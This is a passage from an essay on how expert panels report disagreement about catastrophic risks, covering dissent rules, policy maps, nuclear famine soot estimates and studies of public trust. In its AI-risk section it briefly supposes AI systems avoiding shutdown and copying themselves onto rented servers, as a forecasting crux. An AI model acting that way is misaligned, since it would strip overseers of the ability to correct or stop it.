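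Headlines can also omit the conditions attached to a number. The median expert's date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence assumes that it arrives before 2100. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it does not, the probability by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 50, or 40 per cent, rather than 50 per cent. A footnote to the same results describes the milestone as exceeding top human performance, a higher standard than the survey's own definition. The discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records an earlier mistake of this kind. The institute had presented forecasts of the panel's later judgements as probabilities of the events themselves, and it corrected its report after a reader complained.

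These are reasons to publish the exact question beside every figure, but they do not make words safer than numbers. Experts who agree on a phrase such as "low but uncertain" may never discover that they have different probabilities in mind unless they are asked for numbers. Ranges help even readers who want only a best guess. In the studies that Cooke and colleagues reviewed, averages of experts' best guesses had errors 46 per cent larger than those of the medians of pooled distributions, with experts weighted equally in both methods.

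### When a range is enough

A range is informative when the experts have answered the same question, their estimates form a single cluster, and readers can use the width of the range to make decisions. Estimates of total sea-level rise nearly meet these conditions. An engineer can build a barrier for 111 centimetres of rise and leave room to heighten it for 238, without knowing which glaciologist gave which estimate.

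A range hides the dispute when the estimates fall into separate groups. The simplest check is to plot every estimate as a dot, without names, and look for gaps. If half the dots lie near 0.1 per cent and half near 10 per cent, the panel should find out what the two groups disagree about instead of looking for a better average. It should also label the dots by field, since the tournament's pooled median would have concealed that the experts and the superforecasters gave systematically different answers.

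Even a continuous spread of estimates can mislead if it comes from different questions. For example, one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculations for engineered pandemics covers only research accidents, while the Oxford survey covers every kind of engineered pandemic. Asking the people who gave these estimates about the same set of causes would show how much of the gap comes from disagreement.

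## Minority statements and maps of competing positions

When a panel's estimates fall into separate groups, it can let dissenters explain their views in minority statements, or it can draw up a position map, which describes all the competing views in the same format.

### Signed dissents and government reservations

The US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, have published dissents on radiation risk, the subject on which the geneticists of 1956 tried to present a united view. In 1980 an Academies committee reported on low doses of radiation. Researchers had evidence of how many cancers high doses caused, and they needed a curve to extend it to low doses. The committee preferred a curve that gave an intermediate risk. Its chairman, Edward Radford, wrote a separate statement favouring a straight line, which implies more cancers at low doses. Another member, Harald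 Rossi, wrote one favouring a curve that implies fewer. The report included both statements under the two members' names, so readers could see that the dispute was about the shape of the curve and that the majority had critics on both sides.

A signed statement can also explain why estimates vary widely. In 1986 the physicist Richard Feynman added a personal appendix to a presidential commission's report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. He wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ran from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones, and he explained why he distrusted the managers' figures. The shuttles flew 135 missions in all, and two ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68.

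Other advisory bodies restrict dissents more tightly. A US commission on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, set its rules in *Guidelines for Dissenting Report(s)*. Only voting members could dissent, and they had to give their names and affiliations and explain why they had voted against a specific recommendation. Each dissent went into an appendix and could be no longer than one page, even if several members wrote it together. Feynman's appendix was several times that length. The page limit also favours dissenters who share the same reason, because members with different reasons have to share the page or write separately.

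In the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD), the recorded objections came from governments. The assessment brought together 110 governments and 400 experts under a bureau with 30 members from governments and 30 from civil society (McIntyre 2009, *Global report*). Governments reviewed its global summary in detail in Johannesburg in April 2008. IAASTD's *Statement by Governments on Executive Summary* lists 58 countries that approved the summary of the synthesis report. It also lists three that did not fully approve it, Australia, Canada and the United States, whose reservations appear in an annex. Britain approved the assessment a few months after the meeting (Ishii-Eiteman and Li Ching 2008, *The IAASTD Report*).

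The reservations kept three important governments from blocking the text, but some of them are of little use to a reader. In IAASTD's *Reservations on Executive Summary*, Australia writes that it "cannot agree with all assertions and options in the report", but does not say which. In IAASTD's *Reservations on NAE Report*, Canada objects to the volume on North America and Europe, mentioning concerns about balance, policy suggestions and ambiguities. The summary would also have passed under Bressler and Alstott's 90 per cent rule, since 58 of 61 governments (95 per cent) approved it, but the other three would have had no place in the report to object. A panel could require every reservation to identify a sentence and give a reason, as Tuvalu did in its IPCC footnote. But a government with a general complaint, for instance that the authors chose the wrong questions, would have no single sentence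 to identify.

The Medicaid guidelines did not require the majority to reply to dissents. In the agricultural annex, Canada's reservation directly follows Australia's, with no reply in between. A reader who finds a dissent convincing therefore can't tell whether the majority had a good answer or none. A panel could require a reply of equal length, but this would give the majority the last word, and if the dissenters could answer in turn, the exchange might never end. Even if each side writes only one text, they may address different questions because each side chooses its own. A position map avoids this by putting the same questions to both sides.

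### Mapping policies and their consequences

The economist Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on reducing emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch have developed a method for mapping policy disputes. In *Cartography of pathways* (2015), they reject two common ways of dividing the work between experts and politicians. In the technocratic model, experts recommend both the goals and the means. In the "decisionist" model, politicians set the goals and experts give supposedly neutral advice about the means. Edenhofer and Kowarsch argue that both models fail because people can judge a goal properly only once they know what reaching it would take.

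They illustrate this with a government that wants to keep warming below 2°C at the lowest cost. It taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy, and energy companies respond by growing large amounts of fuel crops. Clearing land for the crops releases carbon dioxide, which undoes some of the benefit, and food prices rise. The government has to add food security to its goals, and it might even reconsider the 2°C limit. An assessment that treated the limit as fixed would have left out that possibility.

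The assessment they propose has three stages:

1. Researchers and the people affected define the problem. If they can't agree on a definition, they explore the rival ones.
2. They work out several policy pathways, each a combination of goals and means, and trace the practical consequences, including side effects on other goals.
3. After governments have chosen and acted, researchers examine what happened, and the next assessment starts from there.

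Experts have no special authority in the public debate or the decision, which come between the second and third stages. Consensus has a smaller role than in an ordinary assessment. It can apply only to whether the account of each pathway is consistent and scientifically sound. Experts who disagree about whether to build a vaccine factory might still agree on what it would cost and how many doses it could produce.

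The IPCC has used parts of this approach. A 2011 special report compared rival accounts of the future of bioenergy, and in 2014 the working group on reducing emissions set out the implications of more and less ambitious climate goals without recommending one. Edenhofer and Kowarsch would like future reports to go further and describe the world at 1.5, 2 and 3.5°C of warming. They admit that the work is laborious, that much of the necessary research does not exist, and that many governments don't want anyone to evaluate their policies.

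A more basic difficulty is that no report can cover every pathway, so somebody has to choose which ones to include. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that the "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". They want policymakers and other interested groups to help select a set of pathways that reflects the main disputed values. But the participating groups may agree to leave out an option they all dislike. For example, a committee of officials from nuclear-armed states might never ask for a pathway that ends in nuclear disarmament.

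The philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown criticise the model in their 2017 chapter *Inductive Risk, Deferred Decisions, and Climate Science Advising*. "Inductive risk" is the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim. How much evidence a scientist should demand depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which is a value judgement. *Climate science advice and values*, a thesis about the model and the IPCC, explains that Edenhofer and Kowarsch try to deal with this by leaving the final choice between alternatives to policymakers. Havstad and Brown object that scientists make such judgements throughout their work, when they select data, build models and define categories. The finished pathways that policymakers see therefore already contain many of these judgements.

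Suppose an author must decide whether one simulation is enough evidence to leave out a pathway in which smoke from a nuclear war ruins harvests. Wrongly leaving it out could lead to deaths, and wrongly including it could waste money on food stores. The author could leave the choice to ministers by presenting both versions. But ten such choices, each with two reasonable options, would produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the report, which no minister will compare.

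The criticism refutes any claim that a map leaves all the value judgements to politicians. It is a weaker objection to the map itself, because Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept that facts and values are entangled and ask experts to disclose the important assumptions. A panel could vary its choices one at a time and report the ones that change the advice. But this method could miss choices that matter only in combination, and someone still has to decide how large a change is worth reporting.

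### Looking for cruxes about AI

Disputes about facts also need a map, and the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to its 2022 tournament shows how hard one can be to draw. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and the results came out in 2024. The institute recruited 11 people sceptical about AI risk (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 experts concerned about it. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group a median of 31.

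Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent during the project, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Arguments explain only part of these small changes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

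The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the main issue. They proposed questions that would mostly have an answer by 2030, and estimated the risk of catastrophe for each possible answer. The institute illustrates a fairly informative crux with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25 per cent. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of "yes", which would lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent, while "no" would raise it to 29.7. Before she knows the answer, she should expect her estimate to move by

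0.2 × (25 − 6.2) + 0.8 × (29.7 − 25) ≈ 7.5 percentage points.

A question can move both sides this much without bringing them any closer. Each person's estimates for "yes" and "no", weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is, must average out to her present estimate. If two opponents consider "yes" equally likely, the gap they expect after one answer is smaller only to the extent that it is larger after the other, unless an answer makes them change places. The best questions for closing a gap are therefore ones on which they make different predictions, as in this invented example:

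| | Chance of "yes" | Risk now | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned expert | 90% | 20% | 22% | 2% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 1% | 9.1% | 0.1% |

The gap is 19 points now and would shrink to about 13 after a "yes" and 2 after a "no".

The participants found nothing nearly so effective. Their best question for this purpose was whether the evaluation group now called METR would find before 2030 that AI systems had certain abilities to act on their own, including avoiding being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 per cent. Even this question was ambiguous. One reader of the results asked whether an AI system would qualify by renting servers from several companies to run copies of itself, or would have to break into secure computing centres, which is much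 harder. Two participants could therefore have given different probabilities because they interpreted the question differently.

The institute attributes most of the remaining gap to expectations about the more distant future. The groups disagreed about how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant area, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These disagreements stemmed from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

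The sceptics and the concerned group agreed more about the long run. They also estimated the probability that AI would cause a broader set of severe harms, including very low well-being and large falls in population, over the next thousand years. The median was 30 per cent among the sceptics and 40 per cent among the concerned group. Some sceptics also regarded a 1 per cent risk as high, and one thought that a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance. A minister who saw only "0.12 to 20 per cent" would miss both points and might wrongly conclude that the sceptics wanted no action.

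This map covers two camps and does not show how many experts belong to either. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, and found the concerned ones through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Both groups also thought it would be highly informative to learn whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. The institute thinks they would mainly treat such changes as a sign of new evidence, but giving weight to peers' views also means that the 11 opinions on each side are not fully independent.

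### Would a nuclear war cause a global famine?

The dispute about nuclear famine is easier to map because it concerns a chain of physical steps. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and the fires produce soot. Rain removes most soot from the lower atmosphere within about a week, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, the stable layer above the weather, can remain for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the ground. Researchers on both sides accept these steps and agree that enough soot in the stratosphere would damage harvests around the world, but they disagree about how much would get there.

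Brian Toon, Alan Robock and their colleagues have argued since 2007 that even a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs could put about 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. In 2022 a team led by Lili Xia, which included Robock and Toon, estimated that this much soot would leave about 250 million people without food by the end of the second year if international food trade stopped. For a war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tonnes, their estimate was more than 5 billion people. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to have much effect on the climate. Robock and Toon replied that the simulated district, modelled on part of Atlanta, had too little fuel and that the simulation ended too soon.

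| Question | High-soot view | Low-soot view | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much fuel is there? | It rises with population, so dense cities contain a great deal | It depends on land use and building type, and may be much lower | Surveys of fuel in many kinds of city |
| How much of it becomes soot? | Fires merge into a firestorm that burns nearly everything | Fires may not merge, and rubble may burn poorly | Experiments with rubble, and smoke measurements from urban fires |
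| How high does the soot rise? | Heat and moisture carry it up, and sunlight lifts it further | Wind and rain keep most of it low | Several teams simulating the same fire, and checks against wildfires |
| Would people starve? | Yes, if harvests fail and trade stops | Not because of smoke, though war could still disrupt trade | Research on crops, food stocks and trade after sudden cooling |

Part of the disagreement about fuel is over how to count it. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) compares the methods. Toon and colleagues used a baseline of 11 tonnes of fuel per person. A later study of Washington, D.C., found between 3.2 and 37.9 tonnes per person, depending on the type of district. Surveys based on land use found 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre of ground in American cities. At 2,000 people per square kilometre, 11 tonnes per person is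 22 kilograms per square metre, so the two methods nearly agree.

In a city with 20,000 people per square kilometre, the same baseline gives 220 kilograms per square metre. A survey of homes in the Indian city of Kanpur in the early 1990s found an average of 30 kilograms per square metre of floor. At that rate, seven-storey buildings would have to cover all the ground to reach 220. This rough comparison leaves out vehicles, shops and fuel depots, but it suggests that a figure per person may be too high for crowded cities with few possessions per household, and that a survey would be most useful there.

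The committee that wrote the Academies report estimates emissions with a formula from research on burning vegetation:

E = A × F × C × S,

where A is the area burned, F the fuel per unit of area, C the share of the fuel that burns and S the soot produced per unit of burned fuel. To find how much affects the climate, one must also multiply by the share that reaches the stratosphere. Take a war that burns 1,000 square kilometres of cities, with these illustrative values:

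| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel per square metre | 20 kg | 200 kg |
| Share that burns | 50% | 100% |
| Share of burned fuel that becomes soot | 1% | 2% |
| Share of soot that reaches the stratosphere | 10% | 80% |
| Soot in the stratosphere | 0.01 million tonnes | 3.2 million tonnes |

Each of the four differences is a factor of ten or less, but multiplied together they come to a factor of 320. The steps are also connected. In simulations by Wagman and colleagues (2020), which the committee describes, smoke rose higher when fuel loads were heavier. Someone who expects more fuel should therefore also expect a larger share of the soot to reach the stratosphere, which helps to explain why estimates fall into two camps.

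The evidence on how high smoke rises is mixed. The stratosphere begins 7 to 8 kilometres up near the poles and 16 to 18 near the equator. The National Academies give an estimated height of 9 to 12 kilometres for the smoke from the Hamburg firestorm of 1943, which could have reached the stratosphere over Hamburg but would have fallen well short of it in the tropics. But smoke can keep rising after a fire because it absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air. After the Australian wildfires of 2019–20, smoke climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres in about two months. In simulations, moisture condensing in a plume can also lift it by several kilometres. The same moisture can wash soot out, a process the National Academies committee calls a major unknown.

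The US Congress had asked for the report, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, paid for it. The committee proposed four scenarios for future research, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads, but did no modelling of its own and did not estimate deaths. It concluded that scientists can simulate the climate's response fairly well but know much less about how a war would unfold, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would react. Because uncertainty accumulates at each step, nobody can precisely predict the consequences of any particular war. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported that the committee also wanted researchers to pay less attention to the extremes and more to the range of results a war could have.

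The committee's main proposal was a set of comparison projects in which several teams run their models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists have done for decades. This would show whether Reisner's and Toon's groups disagree because of their models or because of the fuel and weather they put into them. But the committee declined to rank its many recommendations. The numbers above are a reason to start with fuel in dense cities and the height of the smoke, which together account for a factor of 80 out of 320. Different illustrative values could change that order, so the comparison projects should test it before anyone spends heavily on surveys.

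The National Academies' summary lists the uncertainties at each step. A map would add which research group holds each view and what that view implies for policy. If the high-soot view is right, countries far from any war have a direct stake in the size of nuclear arsenals, and a large first strike could starve the attacker's own people even if nobody struck back. In *Earth in Flames*, Robock and Toon (2025) conclude from this that keeping nuclear arsenals is dangerous for everyone. If the low-soot view is right, a regional war would still kill millions, but countries outside it would have less reason to prepare for failed harvests and more to prepare for interrupted supplies of grain, fuel and fertiliser.

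Some measures make sense on either view. Food reserves, for example, would help after a loss of trade or a large volcanic eruption. Edenhofer and Kowarsch hope a map will reveal this kind of overlap. A map should also state that Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons and that Robock and Toon campaign against them. The objection to printing these facts is that some readers will use them as a reason to skip the calculations, though neither fact shows that a calculation is wrong.

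### Which views qualify

Both camps in the famine dispute have published models that others can examine, so a panel could hardly leave either out. In other cases, it is harder to decide which positions to include. In September 2025, while the Trump administration was promoting climate sceptics, a 16-member National Academies panel reaffirmed that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare (Harvey and Waldman, 2025, *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*). According to *Credible climate planning* (2026), the panel cited no contrarian research and mentioned a rival report from the US Department of Energy only briefly, without discussing its content.

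The panel had a good reason for this, since giving a weak minority the same space as a well-supported majority creates false balance, the impression that experts are evenly divided when they are not. But a reader who had found the Department of Energy's report persuasive would have learned nothing from the panel about where it went wrong. A panel could answer any rival government report once, briefly and on the evidence, without presenting it as an equal alternative. The drawback is that a ministry could then get almost any theory into the assessment by publishing it first.

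A panel on catastrophic risks would need a rule for deciding which views to include, and every option has defects. The panel could include any view that at least a tenth of its authors hold. With 20 authors, two would be enough, and a few governments could arrange that through their nominations. The rule would also exclude any view held only by people whom nobody nominated. Outside judges could decide instead, but someone would have to appoint them, and they may share the majority's training and blind spots.

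A test of evidence depends less on who sits on the panel. A view could qualify if at least one analysis that others can check supports it and its supporters state what finding would make them give it up. This would admit both sides of the famine dispute and exclude an unsupported claim that the danger is exaggerated. But it would also exclude some early warnings. In 2007 the simpler estimates of rapid ice loss had not been peer reviewed, and evidence about engineered pathogens may be too dangerous for others to check. The panel could list such views separately as untested, but a long list would make it hard for readers to find an important warning.

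Printing the number of authors or independent research groups behind each position would reduce false balance. For nuclear famine, counting groups is better than counting papers, because Toon, Robock and their collaborators have published many papers with the same assumptions about fuel. But independence is a matter of degree, and counting groups gives careless modelling the same weight as careful modelling. Allocating space in proportion to support would overcorrect, because a position with 3 per cent support would get three lines on a 100-line page, too few for a reader to follow an argument about soot chemistry.

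### Strategic dissent and pressure on dissenters

Once a report guarantees space for dissent, people may dissent to weaken it. A government that can't delete a finding could nominate an author to object to it, and an industry could pay for the one analysis needed to pass the test of evidence. A well-financed lobby will easily supply evidence and disclose its funding, while an independent scientist from a poor country may lack the time and staff to do so.

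Conflict-of-interest rules offer another defence. The National Academies treat a financial interest that a committee's work could directly affect as a conflict. They allow someone with a conflict to serve only if they can find nobody without one who has the necessary expertise, and they disclose the conflict publicly. A panel could apply the same standard to dissenters. This would stop a company's employee from using a dissent to attack a finding that threatens the company, but it could also silence an employee who knows that the danger is greater than her employer admits.

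Limiting a minority statement to about a page discourages dissenters from burying a finding under objections, and busy officials may read something that short. A technical argument often needs more space, as Feynman's did. The panel could print one page in the report and put the full argument and data online. Most readers would then see only the short version, so simple objections would still have an advantage over complicated ones, regardless of which were right.

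Signatures make dissenters answerable for what they write and let readers check their expertise and interests, but they also expose dissenters to retaliation. A scientist at a weapons laboratory who argues that her country's arsenal could cause a global famine may lose her clearance or her job. A government may decline to renominate an author who dissents. In such cases, an independent official could confirm the dissenter's qualifications, publish any conflict of interest and withhold the name. Lobbyists would want the same protection, and readers would have to trust the official. Withholding the name might not protect the dissenter anyway, because in a field with only a few dozen specialists, colleagues will often recognise who made an argument.

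## How readers respond to reported disagreement

The geneticists of 1956 hid their disagreements partly because they believed the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty. Psychologists have since tested that belief. They typically assign people at random to read different versions of the same text, then compare the groups' understanding of the text, trust in the figures and their authors, and support for action.

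Many of these studies report their results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If *d* is 0.5, the average member of one group typically scores higher than about 69 per cent of the other group. If *d* is 0.1, the figure is about 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected if the groups' averages were the same.

### How people read likelihood words

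The IPCC's calibrated language works only if readers know what the words mean, and most do not. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey that Budescu and his colleagues published in 2014, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports that contained the terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", then estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey, with a lower and an upper bound. In every sample, people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended.

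According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27 per cent of people who had the IPCC's table of definitions understood its probability terms as the IPCC does. Among people who saw the numbers in the sentences themselves, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", 40 per cent did, so most still misread the terms. The numbers also brought interpretations in different languages closer together, which would matter to a UN panel.

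The IPCC's definitions are part of the problem. Budescu and other colleagues asked Americans what the four terms mean in daily use, used the answers to set new boundaries, and tested these on the British and Australian samples. About 40 per cent of interpretations fitted the new boundaries, compared with 26 per cent for the IPCC's. The IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were much narrower than in ordinary usage. Budescu recommends new ranges that do not overlap, with numbers beside every term. He would also let report writers narrow a range when the evidence allows, for example to "likely (65–75%)". If the IPCC changed its boundaries, its new reports would no longer be comparable with its older ones, but a new panel would not have this problem.

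Likelihood words are even less suitable for catastrophic risks. *Verbal probabilities* notes that people's interpretations depend on how severe or memorable a hazard's consequences are, so "unlikely" may suggest one probability for a hailstorm and another for a nuclear war. The IPCC's scale is also too coarse at the bottom. The estimates for engineered pandemics differ by a factor of up to 14,000, but all are below 1 per cent a year, so all would count as "exceptionally unlikely". Adding "(0–1%)" would not distinguish them, so a panel would have to print the estimates themselves.

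### Whether ranges cost trust

In four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether admitting uncertainty makes people trust a figure less. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure for unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature since 1880. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The average scores were:

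| Version | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the figure | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and verbal statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the figure as less certain without significantly lowering their trust in it, while the verbal statement lowered trust in both the figure and the writers. Across the four online experiments, trust in the figure fell by a *d* of 0.15 with the range and 0.55 with the verbal statement. Trust in the writers fell by 0.03 and 0.21, respectively.

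On the BBC website, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9 per cent made no detectable difference to readers' trust in the number or its source, although these readers had volunteered for the survey and already trusted the statisticians. The results also held in an experiment on a contested subject, migration to Britain. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less in general, but they reacted to the ranges in the same way as everyone else. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with Covid-19 statistics and 10,519 participants. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source.

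When a news article reported only that unemployment had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000", with no central estimate, people trusted the numbers less than when the article gave no uncertainty (*d* ≈ 0.36). Printing the same range beside the estimate of 116,000 had no significant effect. A panel that omits the central value because its experts fall into two camps might therefore have to accept some loss of trust in its figures, though trust in the civil servants responsible for the numbers did not fall significantly in either case.

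Van der Bles and colleagues gave some participants a range half as wide as the original and others one twice as wide, and both groups found the figure about equally uncertain. Ranges may therefore preserve trust partly because readers don't notice how wide they are. That does little harm with unemployment figures, but a reader who overlooks the width of "0.1 to 20 per cent" misses the experts' main point.

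All of these ranges described the margin of error around a measurable fact. Readers might react differently to a range that exists because experts disagree.

### Experts who are unsure and experts who disagree

A panel can often report the same spread of estimates either by writing that its experts put a risk between 1 and 10 per cent, or by writing that some put it at 1 per cent and others at 10. *Conflict aversion* (Smithson 1999) found in three studies that people generally prefer two sources who agree on a vague estimate to two equally believable sources who contradict each other, and that they consider the conflicting sources less credible. Smithson suggests that a contradiction makes people suspect the sources and forces them to disagree with at least one.

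Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, measured the loss of credibility. They asked 195 British and American adults to imagine buying a new medicine after reading two people's opinions of it. In one version both said that it helped 30 to 70 per cent of patients. In the other, one said 30 per cent and the other 70. Participants rated the pair's credibility from 0 to 100:

| Occupation of the two sources | Both say 30–70% | One says 30%, the other 70% |
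|---|---|---|
| None given | 49 | 38 |
| Doctors | 62 | 51 |
| Politicians | 41 | 26 |

Disagreement lowered the credibility rating of every pair of sources by at least 11 points (*d* between 0.5 and 0.7). Participants were also less certain that the medicine worked and less inclined to choose it. But they rated doctors who disagreed about as credible as unidentified people who agreed, and 36 per cent of participants rated the conflicting sources at least as highly as the agreeing ones.

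In a further experiment with 240 people, Zhu and colleagues asked half the participants to rate two unidentified sources who disagreed, then told them that both were doctors and asked again. The credibility rating rose from 39 to 55, level with that of unidentified sources who agreed. Participants who learned the occupation at the start gave a rating of only 49. Revealing it later may have raised the rating more partly because people asked the same question again after learning one new fact may feel they should change their answer. Either way, a panel would do well to print the qualifications of the experts on each side.

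None of the sources explained their estimates, so participants could account for the contradiction only by doubting somebody's competence or honesty. A position map would give a reason for the difference, for instance that one study included older patients. This might reduce such doubts, but the experiments did not test it.

People do not always dislike conflicting sources more than vague ones. When the possible outcome was bad, Smithson's participants were almost evenly split between the two, and when a bad outcome was very probable they preferred conflicting sources, perhaps because one of those sources offered some hope. They still found conflicting sources less credible. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports that when people chose between a small certain sum and a larger uncertain one, it made no difference whether the odds were vague or disputed.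 They showed a strong dislike of conflict only when they had to choose between a vague gamble and a disputed one. A minister who reads a single assessment has no such comparison to make, unless a rival report claims that the experts agree.

Concealing a disagreement can also reduce trust if it becomes known later. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* reports a randomised trial in which about 330 people were given one of two versions of a government announcement about a Covid-19 vaccine, one certain and one that admitted uncertainty. Both groups trusted the government's representative equally at first. After they read conflicting information, trust fell sharply in both groups, but it fell further among those who had been given the certain version, leaving a gap with a *d* of 0.34.

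### How insurers price a disagreement

Insurers regularly make decisions about rare disasters, so they are a better guide to how officials might react than volunteers who imagine buying medicine. *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (Cabantous, 2007) studied French actuaries. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 80 American insurers, most of them actuaries. The insurers set premiums for homes that would each suffer $100,000 of damage in a flood, hurricane or fire. Two modelling firms either agreed that the yearly probability was 1 per cent, agreed that it was between 0.5 and 2 per cent, or disagreed, with one estimating 0.5 per cent and the other 2 per cent.

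Compared with when the firms agreed on 1 per cent, the average one-year premium was 25 per cent higher when they agreed on a range and 30 per cent higher when they disagreed. The difference between those two increases was small enough to be due to chance. For fires, the insurers charged 8 per cent less when the firms disagreed than when they agreed on a range.

Premiums may have been higher than for the agreed 1 per cent partly because the arithmetic mean of 0.5 and 2 per cent is 1.25 per cent, which would justify a 25 per cent increase even if insurers did not dislike uncertainty. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this, but they put the expected loss at $1,125, when 1.25 per cent of $100,000 is $1,250. However, the median premiums rose by 50 per cent or more, so many of the insurers probably did charge extra for the uncertainty.

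The insurers judged the modelling firms most harshly for disagreeing about fires. When the firms agreed on an estimate of 1 per cent, 58 per cent of insurers thought that both had done their work very well, compared with only 20 per cent when the firms disagreed. The difference was not significant for floods or hurricanes. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires and expect experts to agree about them, but they did not find disagreement about hurricanes especially unusual. If other readers think the same way, a panel would lose more credibility by disagreeing about how often asteroids hit the Earth than by disagreeing about AI.

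The experiment also suggests that disagreement does not always lead to inaction, since the insurers responded by protecting themselves more. But insurers can pass the cost of caution on to their customers, while a government has to find the money itself and may prefer to wait.

### Belief and support for action

Research on science communication gives some support to the fear that reporting dissent does harm. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) examined 48 experimental studies and found that most of the harmful effects came from reports of disagreement among experts rather than other kinds of uncertainty, such as margins of error. The harm is usually small. In an earlier experiment, with a sample that matched the census for age, education and gender, Gustafson and Rice (2019) found that describing findings as uncertain usually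 had no significant effect, though disagreement occasionally had a small negative one.

The strongest evidence that dissent delays action comes from a survey experiment in Aklin and Urpelainen's *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014). Participants read about an environmental policy with different levels of scientific certainty behind it, and even modest dissent reduced their support. In *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions* (2011), Ding, Maibach and colleagues surveyed Americans and found that those who thought scientists agreed more were more likely to support climate policy. A survey cannot show which came first, since people who dislike a policy may prefer to believe that scientists are divided.

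If dissent reduces support, announcing a consensus ought to increase it. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, told some of their 10,527 participants that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Participants had underestimated this figure by 12 percentage points on average. Compared with a control group, the message had these effects:

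| Outcome | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

People learned the number, but it hardly changed their beliefs and had no clear effect on their support for action. The message corrected misperceptions most among people who had not heard it before, and it worked at least as well on those who distrusted climate scientists. The samples were not representative, since two-thirds of participants had a degree and four-fifths lived in cities. Each person also saw only one message, and repetition might have a larger effect.

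Većkalov and colleagues also tested a longer message, which added that 88 per cent of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. It did no better than the shorter one at raising concern or support. The researchers suggest that 88 per cent may be too low to persuade people. The longer message also did no measurable harm, although it implied that about one scientist in eight did not share the view. This is only weak evidence that people tolerate a reported minority, because participants also read about the 97 per cent.

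The results are compatible with Aklin and Urpelainen's. Većkalov and colleagues' participants already thought that about 85 per cent of scientists agreed, so they learned little from reading that 97 per cent did, whereas news of a serious split would have surprised them. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes an experiment in which some participants read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agreed and others read that 63 per cent did. Participants' beliefs moved with the level of agreement they perceived.

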